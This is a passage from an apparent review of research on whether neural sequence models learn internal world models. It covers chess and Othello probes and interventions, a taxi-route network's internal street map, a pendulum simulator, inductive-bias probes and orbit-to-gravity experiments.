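Balogh and Jelasity found the same disconnection in two other ways. They trained some models both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a probe. When these models were trained on 10 million random games, the probe identified the pieces in unseen games with an accuracy that rounds to 100%, yet the illegal-move oracle still beat the model 97.6% of the time. They also examined the illegal moves that the board-state oracle drew from the ordinary model trained on the same data. Only 14% of these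 moves would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe, so errors in that board can't explain the other 86%.

Finally, they calculated which small change to the network's last layer would most affect the probe's error, and which would most affect the error in predicting the next token. The two changes were in almost perpendicular directions in every model.

They conclude that the board states read by probes had no causal role in the predictions of most of these models. The evidence supports this for the last layer, the only one they probed. A network might use the board in earlier layers to work out which moves are legal, then carry an unused copy of it to the last layer. The perpendicular directions add little evidence for the conclusion, since two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models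 and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, edited the internal board of a chess-playing network and presents the effects as evidence that the network does use it. The last-layer results do show that an accurate probe of that layer can't be taken as a sign that a model will follow the rules.

### Worst cases and ordinary play

An attack that finds no error proves very little, because a better attack may find one. Adversarial detours alone would have made the model trained on human games look nearly sound, since they succeeded only 7% of the time. The illegal-move oracle succeeded 39% of the time, and a variant that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of taking the highest, reached 48%.

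A successful attack, however, is weak evidence of how often errors occur in normal use. In unseen ordinary games, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move about once in 700 moves. Against the illegal-move oracle, it made one roughly once in every 26 of its own moves. The oracle checks the model's reply to every possible move before choosing one, which no normal opponent does. The ordinary rate matters more for a chess program that people play for fun, while the worst case matters when someone has a reason to provoke an error or when one illegal step would have serious consequences.

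A forced error also doesn't show which part of the model's knowledge is at fault. If the model tries to move a piece from an empty square, it has evidently lost track of the board. But the most common errors included moving a blocked piece and failing to respond to a check, and either could come from losing track of the board or from not knowing the rule.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, gave a network the board position directly, so it did not have to keep track of the pieces. The 270-million-parameter network chose a legal move in every ordinary test position, in 96% to 99.6% of positions of kinds excluded from its training, such as boards with three white queens, and in 90.2% of extreme ones with up to 15 white knights. So a transformer can apply the rules in strange positions when it is given the board,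 which suggests that losing track of the pieces causes many of the failures in Balogh and Jelasity's models. The comparison is only suggestive, because this network was larger and nobody searched for the positions most likely to make it fail.

Attacks on soundness have two practical advantages over the compression and distinction tests. They need no threshold for what a model accepts, since the chosen move is either legal or not. They also don't require the domain to be a finite automaton. For example, a finite automaton can't handle brackets nested to any depth, because it can't count an unlimited number of open brackets. But a short program can check whether a closing bracket is legal after a given sequence, and the definition of soundness requires only that check. The illegal-move oracle also needs the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't release.

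Soundness doesn't measure what a model leaves out. A taxi-route model that never used half the streets in Manhattan would be sound if all its turns were legal, but a map drawn from its routes would lack those streets.

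## What a model's internal representations show

Vafa and colleagues judged their taxi networks mainly by the routes they produced. Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity. Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers for every token in a sequence, and later layers use these lists to compute the next token. Each list has 512 numbers in the Othello networks and 1,600 in the largest taxi networks. If a network keeps track of the board or the taxi, that information must be somewhere in these lists.

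### How a probe works

Researchers build a probe for one square of an Othello board in four steps:

1. Run the network on many games and save its list of numbers, *x*, after each move.
2. Use the rules to work out whether the square was empty, black or white at that moment.
3. Train a classifier on most of these examples to predict the square's state from *x*.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

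A linear probe reads a network's internal activations, which are numbers, without changing the network. It computes one weighted sum of these numbers for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the largest sum. Suppose a probe for the state of a board square reads only two numbers, 0.2 and 0.9, and its weights are (1, 0) for empty, (0, 1) for black and (0, −1) for white. The sums are 0.2, 0.9 and −0.9, so the probe reports a black disk. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

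An accurate probe may reveal little about the network, because the input may already contain the answer in a simple form. In Othello, disks never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it is one of the four starting squares or appears in the list of moves. A probe that reads only whether squares are occupied doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could read it directly from the input.

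A flexible probe may also learn to compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network's representations. One safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does as well there, its accuracy is not evidence of what the original network learned in training.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another safeguard. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be a verb. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define

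selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low we cannot tell whether the probe relied on the relevant structure or on spurious features. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

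*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its probe got 74.5% of these labels right, which made it look unselective, although another test in the paper had suggested otherwise. Each random label depends only on the word it is assigned to, and a language model's activity usually identifies the word it has just read, so the representation helps the probe predict the label.

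A control is most useful when it tests for the specific shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising how early a state was. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes had a higher AUC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they had detected more than position.

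### The board inside Othello-GPT

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The list of numbers may contain by-products that no later layer uses, as Balogh and Jelasity's work on chess networks suggested. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the numbers so that the probe decodes a different state, let the network continue, and check whether its output fits the new state.

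Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million random games of Othello. It received only the list of squares played in each game, without the rules or the board. In unseen games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

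Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so the nonlinear probe was evidently not reconstructing the board on its own.

For the intervention, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activity in the later layers until the probe's reading of one square changed. If *N* moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's *N* likeliest moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move counts twice because it also displaces a legal one, so 0.12 errors means about one illegal move for every 17 boards. On altered boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06. The network can't have memorised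 replies to impossible boards, so its moves must depend on the internal board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why linear probes had failed. The network represents disks as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. The players alternate, so the same internal direction means black after one move and white after the next, and a linear probe for black has nothing constant to find. When the researchers asked for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. They could also edit the board by adding a single direction, *d*, to the activity:

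*x*′ = *x* + *αd*,

where *α* sets the strength. This left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

The network's internal board does not fully explain how it finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several ways to find legal moves, including simpler ones that suffice when few squares are empty.

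Later analysis of Othello-GPT suggests that it works out the state of the board from many local rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron shifts the model's internal representation of the board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's disks. The result is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The rule doesn't apply to other parts of the board. Other neurons respond to arrangements of disks that make a particular move legal. Individual neurons in three of the layers almost perfectly detect about three-quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements in Othello. The evidence doesn't rule out a more general procedure that works alongside these rules.

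A network can represent the board accurately and use that representation to choose moves, yet compute it from many rough, overlapping rules. Such a network does far more than recall games, but it may make mistakes in rare positions where its rules conflict.

Other architectures learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They used an unsupervised method to match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. Because this method learns from no labelled boards, it is less open to the objection that the probe has learned the task itself.

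### A street map inside the taxi network

Beckmann and colleagues applied these methods to the taxi network trained on random walks, whose routes had implied an incoherent map. Vafa and colleagues had already shown that the network's activity could be used to identify which intersection the taxi was at with 99% accuracy. They had not tested whether the network used this information or whether it had learned which streets connect the intersections.

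Beckmann and colleagues read the taxi's position by averaging the network's activity over many visits to each intersection, then finding the average closest to the current activity. In the 18th of the network's 48 layers, this method identified the right intersection 99.7% of the time on unseen rides, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. For 99.6% of intersections, it was right at least 90% of the time. They subtracted the overall average from each intersection's average and called the resulting direction the intersection's feature.

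The researchers looked for streets in the network in two ways. In the steering test, they inserted an intersection's feature into the network's activity, supplied a legal move, and recorded which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and among the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe for each compass direction to predict where a move that way would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

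The steering test probably understates what a network has learned. As a smaller network trained, its top-five score on this test fell from 59% to 32%, even though its probing score and its routes improved. Beckmann and colleagues therefore prefer the probing test for comparing networks.

### Moving the taxi without moving it

To find out whether the network uses its record of the taxi's position, Beckmann and colleagues edited that record. The earlier grid of one-way streets shows how this works. Suppose a taxi bound for corner 9 has reached corner 6, so it should go S. From corner 8 it would have to go E. The edit subtracts the feature for corner 6 from the network's activity, *h*, and adds the feature for corner 8:

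*h*′ = *h* + 1.5*u*₈ − 1.5*u*₆.

The moves in the input still lead to corner 6. If the network chooses its next turn from its internal record, it should now go E.

In 200 such situations in Manhattan, this "teleportation" edit produced the turn suited to the new intersection 93.0% of the time. Edits using features of random intersections produced that turn 8.0% of the time, and it never occurred without an edit. In a larger trial, the edit worked in more than half of the situations for 94.0% of the 4,202 testable intersections.

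The network mostly updates positions that it worked out earlier in the ride, rather than recomputing the taxi's position from the full list of moves each time. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, Beckmann and colleagues could read the current intersection 99.8% of the time. This fell to 14.8% when they erased the position information from all earlier tokens, but only to 91.7% when they kept the last six positions. When they instead removed the information about past moves, the figure was 99.0%.

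A separate part of the activity works as a compass that points to the destination. To find it, the researchers sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination, *θ*, and averaged the activity in each group, *μ*. Two weighted sums over the groups give the compass its axes:

*v*₁ = Σ cos(*θ*) *μ*

*v*₂ = Σ sin(*θ*) *μ*.

The network's current activity along these axes gives the bearing, with a median error of 18.1°. Setting that activity to match a chosen bearing makes the taxi travel roughly in that direction. When these axes are removed, more than 99% of turns are still legal, but the share of rides that reach the destination from 18 to 32 moves away falls from 94% to 23%. Removing two random axes instead leaves that share at 94%. So the network can make legal turns even with little information about which direction to travel.

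### How a correct map leads to illegal turns

The network has to fit features for more than 4,500 intersections into lists of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among the features lies in only 244 dimensions. The features therefore overlap. The angle between an intersection's feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 48°. At that angle, a signal of strength 100 for one intersection also registers at about 67 for the other (100 × cos 48°).

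When the network mistakes one intersection for another, the error is usually harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features. A turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is therefore usually legal at the right one too, and the network can then recover its position within a few moves.

The network starts making errors when the signal for the true intersection weakens and the background noise grows, mostly late in long rides that are still far from the destination. The random origins and destinations in the map-drawing test were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in ordinary rides. On these random pairs, the network failed to reach the destination about 19% of the time, but only 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. More than half of those turns came after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of ordinary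 rides.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns by what had gone wrong and tried to repair the model's internal activity just before each one. In the table, clearing the noise means removing all position signals except the one for the true intersection.

| What went wrong | Share of illegal turns | Repair | Illegal-turn probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a similar feature had the strongest signal | 25% | Clear the noise | 80% |
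| The right intersection had the strongest signal, but others still influenced the turn | 24% | Clear the noise | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection had the strongest signal | 29% | Strengthen the true signal | 75% |
| A signal to give up and stop was active, with much noise | 16% | Clear the noise | 74% |

Random edits of the same size had much less effect. The repairs don't change the network's weights, so the weights must already encode the streets it needs. But both repairs require the researchers to know the taxi's true position. They show that the network would usually make legal turns if its position signal were clean, but they don't give the network a way to clean that signal on its own.

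The researchers also added the true intersection's feature after every move of a ride. The share of map-test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. If a lost position were the only problem and this edit fully corrected it, all three should have come close to 100%. Either one edit per move in a single layer is too weak, or the network has other problems on long rides.

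### The compression and detour tests again

A low compression score suggests that a network treats two routes to the same place as leading to different places. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146 pairs, the network's activity at the end of both routes indicated the correct intersection.

The errors came later, during the continuations. As the researchers moved the destination farther away, illegal turns became more common and the score fell.

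| Moves to the destination | Illegal turns per 1,000 moves | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 21–30 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 46–60 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

At the greatest distance, the continuations were typically about 85 moves long, so at the rate in the last row, roughly half of them would contain an illegal turn. A single illegal turn can make a pair fail. A low score for this network is therefore better evidence that it makes errors on long rides than that it fails to distinguish the two endpoints.

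A fairly high score can be just as misleading, because a network may make the same mistakes after both routes. A smaller random-walk network scored 0.404 early in training, even though only 1.8% of its rides kept to real streets.

The detour figures from the two tests also count different failures. The 49% of invalid routes in the original test includes routes that ended in the wrong place, whereas the 25.6% in the newer runs covers only rides with an illegal turn. Including wrong endings in the newer runs raises their figure to about 36%. The remaining difference is about two and a half times the original standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely but possible explanation.

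### Networks with poorer maps

Beckmann and colleagues made the same measurements on four other taxi networks. Two are the original networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths. The other two are smaller networks that Teoh and colleagues had trained for longer on random walks, one with ordinary training and one with next-latent prediction.

| Network | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Streets (probing test) | Median compass error | Successful detours |
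|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller, next-latent | 99.9% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

(The compass error here is the difference between the direction the researchers set and the direction the taxi travelled.)

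The two networks trained on shortest paths have a working sense of direction, but their activity and behaviour give little sign of an accurate street map. So the defence of the random-walk network doesn't apply to them.

The shortest-path network also shows how much a result can depend on the method of reading. In a separate experiment, a trained probe identified the network's current intersection 92.3% of the time, while the method of averages did so only 53.9% of the time. But when the researchers used the directions from each method for teleportation, those from the probe worked 20.5% of the time and those from the averages 35.5%. The probe's directions were better for reading the position than for changing it. The network could therefore still have a poor map, even though Vafa and colleagues got 91% from their own probe on it.

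Among the three random-walk networks, the smaller ones handle detours better, although their maps are not clearly more accurate. The smaller networks misidentify the taxi's location less often. A wrong intersection had the strongest signal on 1.52% of steps in the large network, compared with 0.56% and 0.24% in the smaller ones.

### Having a map and using it reliably

Whether the random-walk network has a world model depends partly on what the term means. Vafa and colleagues say that a network recovers a world if it generates exactly the sequences that the world allows. The network fails that standard, whatever its internal activity contains. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look for the world's state inside the network, and the same network can pass that test.

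There is a good argument for counting reliable use of an internal map as part of understanding. A map adds little on familiar routes and should help most on long, unfamiliar ones, but that is where the network gets lost. A correct map doesn't help someone who wants directions if the network doesn't use it.

A network that has learned false streets would have to relearn them, while one that loses its place needs a stronger position signal or more practice on long rides. The repairs suggest that the random-walk network loses its place. Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong about this network when they said that their networks were very far from recovering the true street map, though their tests correctly showed that its routes are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

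Beckmann and colleagues suggest measuring separate abilities instead of giving a single verdict on whether a model understands. These abilities can develop at different times. After 5,000 training steps, one of the smaller networks represented the exact set of legal turns for 99.3% of intersections, but the researchers could identify only 40.4% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The network had learned which turns went together before it could reliably tell the intersections apart.

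### A learned pendulum compared with a memoriser

Streets and board games have separate states that researchers can list. A pendulum swings continuously, so a prediction of its motion can be nearly right, and scoring that prediction requires reference points for good and bad results. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a scale with such reference points, called Anchored Recovery Certification. They tested it on TD-MPC2, a system that learns to simulate an environment internally so that it can plan its actions.

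The pendulum's angle *θ* obeys

angular acceleration = −*ω*² sin *θ* − *γ* × (angular velocity) + *κu*,

where the terms stand for gravity, damping and the push *u* from a motor. The simulator predicts the motion several steps ahead. To compare the predicted path with the true one, the researchers use the discrete Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, both free to change speed but not to turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. The score is

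score = 1 − (sum of leash lengths) / (sum of the greatest distances of the true paths from their starting points).

If the true path moves 10 units from its start and the leash must be 4 units long, the score is 0.6. The true equations score 1 and a forecast of no motion scores 0. The floor is the best score among four simple baselines: a memoriser that finds the most similar stored observation and repeats what came next, a variant that searches compressed observations, an untrained network, and the forecast of no motion.

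Francisco and colleagues trained 35 simulators, five in each of seven settings. The scores below are averages for the standard setting.

| Steps ahead | Learned simulator | Memoriser | Settings significantly above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 2 of 7 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 6 of 7 |
| 25 | −0.01 | −0.61 | 0 of 7 |

At 25 steps the simulator still scores higher than the memoriser, but no better than a forecast that the pendulum stays still.

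The comparison seems biased towards the simulator. The memoriser could search only a quarter of the recorded experience, and the researchers scored both systems on the other three quarters. TD-MPC2 normally trains on that whole record, so the simulator had probably seen the test material. The comparison would be fairer if the memoriser could search everything the simulator trained on. The leash measure also doesn't account for speed, so a simulated pendulum that traces the right path too slowly is not penalised.

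Francisco and colleagues also intervened. They nudged the simulator's internal state and compared the change in its forecast with the change that the same nudge would cause in the true pendulum:

relative error = |predicted change − true change| / |true change|.

Predicting no change gives an error of 1. In the standard setting, the simulator's error was 1.00 after 5 steps, 1.61 after 10 and 2.09 after 25. So at 10 steps, where the simulators beat the memoriser most clearly, their response to a nudge was less accurate than no response would have been. The researchers translated internal states into observations using a linear map fitted on unusually fast swings. A simulator that represents the motion in a more complicated way could fail this test even if it had learned the equation.

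## What a model infers from a few new examples

Suppose a taxi starts at corner 1 of the same small grid of one-way streets, and pays a toll after the route ES (east, then south) but not after SS. A learner that tracks the taxi's position predicts a toll after SE, because ES and SE both end at corner 5, while a learner that uses only the first turn predicts no toll, because SE starts like SS. Both rules fit the two examples, so the prediction depends on which rule the learner tends to use.

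Researchers call a learner's preference for some rules over others its inductive bias. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem implies that every useful learner needs one. No learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over all the rules that could have produced the data. A method does well on some problems because its preferences suit them. A system that models a domain should therefore prefer rules that depend on the domain's state.

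Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. It examines what a network learns from small amounts of new data and, despite its name, doesn't read the network's internal activity.

### The inductive bias probe

The test has five steps:

1. Postulate a world model by listing its states and giving a rule that finds the state for every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board.
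2. Generate a small dataset whose labels depend only on the state. One way is to flip a coin for each board and label it 0 or 1, so that two games that reach the same board always have the same label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's predictions for a fixed set of other inputs.
5. Repeat with many datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

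Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They looked at whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike. They didn't score accuracy, because a board missing from a dataset could have either label.

Let *φ*(*x*) be the state of input *x*, and *m*_D(*x*) the network's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) is the chance that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction:

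R-IB = Pr(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′), given that *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′)).

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) is the chance that two inputs in different states get different predictions:

D-IB = Pr(*m*_D(*x*) ≠ *m*_D(*x*′), given that *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′)).

For example, imagine a walker on a line of numbered squares who starts at square 1. R is a step to the right and L a step to the left. The inputs R and RRL both end at square 2, and RR ends at square 3. After fine-tuning on four datasets, a network makes these predictions:

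| Dataset | R (square 2) | RRL (square 2) | RR (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R and RRL get the same prediction in 3 of the 4 rows, so R-IB is 0.75. For D-IB, we compare RR with each of the other two inputs in every row. The predictions differ in 3 of the 8 comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375.

Even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of only about 0.5 here, because coin flips give two different squares the same label half the time. The published scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On such a scale, the toy network's R-IB would be 0.5, since random predictions agree half the time, and its D-IB would be 0.75.

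A network that predicts 1 for everything has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0. A network that guesses separately for each input has the opposite scores, so neither measure means much without the other.

This method works regardless of how the network encodes the state. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two inputs share a state, whereas linear probes of Othello networks worked only with the right description of the disks.

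### Walks on a line and games of Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to walks on a line of up to five squares and to games of Othello. They compared transformers with four other kinds of sequence model that carry a running summary from one token to the next (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). They first pretrained each network to predict the next move. After pretraining, the networks' top predictions were legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99.2% in Othello.

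The table shows each score without pretraining, when fine-tuning started from random weights, and then with it.

| Network | R-IB, five squares | D-IB, five squares | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
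| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, pretraining raised R-IB for every network, but the pretrained transformer had the lowest scores on both measures. All the networks did better when the line had fewer squares.

After pretraining on Othello games, the transformer was no more likely than the untrained version to treat two routes to the same board alike. Its R-IB was 0.703, compared with 0.708 without pretraining (the standard errors are about 0.02). It was more likely to treat different boards alike, with a D-IB of 0.62 compared with 0.84.

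The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. The transformer fails in all three cases, because a learner that relied only on the board would have a perfect R-IB in each, but a score such as 0.70 describes the network combined with one fine-tuning procedure.

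Coin-flip labels are also an unusual thing to learn, because one board's label doesn't help predict the label of a board that differs by a single disk. A network that represents the board square by square therefore gets little help from doing so. Results were different on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to say which colour had more disks on the board, the transformer's accuracy was 75.4% without pretraining and 95.6% with it. Pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about boards, even though its R-IB hadn't changed.

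They used this task and two similar ones to argue that networks with better inductive bias scores adapt better to new tasks. They divided each network's R-IB by (1 − D-IB) and reported how strongly this ratio correlates with accuracy on the new tasks, but not whether the correlations are positive or negative. Calculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the reported sizes (about 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, because its D-IB is 0.99, and it was the worst or nearly the worst on every task. R-IB alone correlates with better results on the disk-counting task, at about 0.5. The argument may therefore hold for R-IB, but the published ratio doesn't support it.

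### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that a network that doesn't group games by their boards might instead group them by the set of legal next moves. Different boards can share the same set, just as different corners did in the street grid.

To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that allow the same moves and pairs that allow different moves. For the transformer, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63, so it was more likely to confuse two boards that allow the same moves. The other four networks had the same tendency, and so did all five on the line.

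The gap on the line could also arise because squares 2, 3 and 4, which allow the same moves, are close together. They are 1.3 squares apart on average, while pairs of squares that allow different moves are 2.3 apart. A network that simply predicts similar labels for nearby squares would also produce a gap. Othello boards that allow the same moves may likewise be more alike than other boards.

Vafa and colleagues found more direct evidence by fine-tuning networks to write out the whole board. When a Mamba network got the board wrong, the incorrect board frequently still had the same legal moves as the true one. Some of these matches are expected, since one misplaced disk often doesn't change which moves are legal. But the pattern fits the taxi network, whose internal features were similar for intersections with the same legal turns.

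### From orbits to a law of gravity

R-IB and D-IB suit worlds with discrete states and yes-or-no labels. A planet's position and speed vary continuously, so two planets are rarely in exactly the same state, but their states can be close. The general version of the test therefore measures how similar a network's predictions are for two inputs and compares this with how similar they should be.

The measure of similarity is

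*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −min over *h* of the average over datasets *D* of loss(*h*(*m*_D(*x*)), *m*_D(*x*′)).

Here *h* is a function that predicts one output from the other, chosen from a set that the researchers specify. In the experiment with planets, *h* returns its input unchanged, and the loss is the squared difference. If a network predicts 2, 5 and 1 for one input after three rounds of fine-tuning, and 3, 5 and 3 for another, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 4. Their average is about 1.67, so *I* is about −1.67.

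The researchers calculate the same score for an oracle, a reference system that receives the true state and fits a simple function of it to each dataset. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's score, then average the network's score within each group. If the network generalises as the oracle does, the two scores match in every group and form a diagonal line when plotted against each other.

Vafa and colleagues used this version to ask whether a network trained on orbits would go from Kepler to Newton. Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, which are ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. For a planet and a sun with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*, the force is

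*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *G* is a constant.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The network received the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals and predicted the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that planets stay where they are.

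The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After being fine-tuned on them, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### The laws that came out

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on the true gravitational force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

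In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). When an oracle that knew the true state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

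They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weak, because all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which can't have changed between them. When no short formula fits the predictions, the search returns whichever one happens to fit the sample best. Sines and cosines turn up because they were among the few building blocks allowed. The oracle's result shows that the search works when there is a simple law to find, so the network's predictions clearly didn't follow Newton's.

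A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network that sees only the orbit can't work out the strength of the force. The researchers partly dealt with this by supplying the true force at two points in every test system. In the experiment on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant, but the predictions were still poor. They then trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search again failed to recover Newton's law and found *F* ∝ *m*₁/e^*r* instead.

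General-purpose language models did little better in a small test. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received 450 positions of a planet with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to infer this as well as apply the law.

### What held the orbit network back

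In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to choices in the network's setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the original network each bin as a separate token instead of a number. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than any other two tokens, so the network has to learn from data which places are near each other.

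The original network had learned only a rough map of positions. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in its token representations that matched the true coordinate, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from a distorted map. The researchers acknowledge that the network may hold a better map in some less direct form, and its excellent predictions suggest that it handles positions more precisely than 0.86 implies.

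Using fewer bins helps. In small experiments on simple waves, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But wide bins make the predictions coarse.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up as the network feeds its own predictions back in, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

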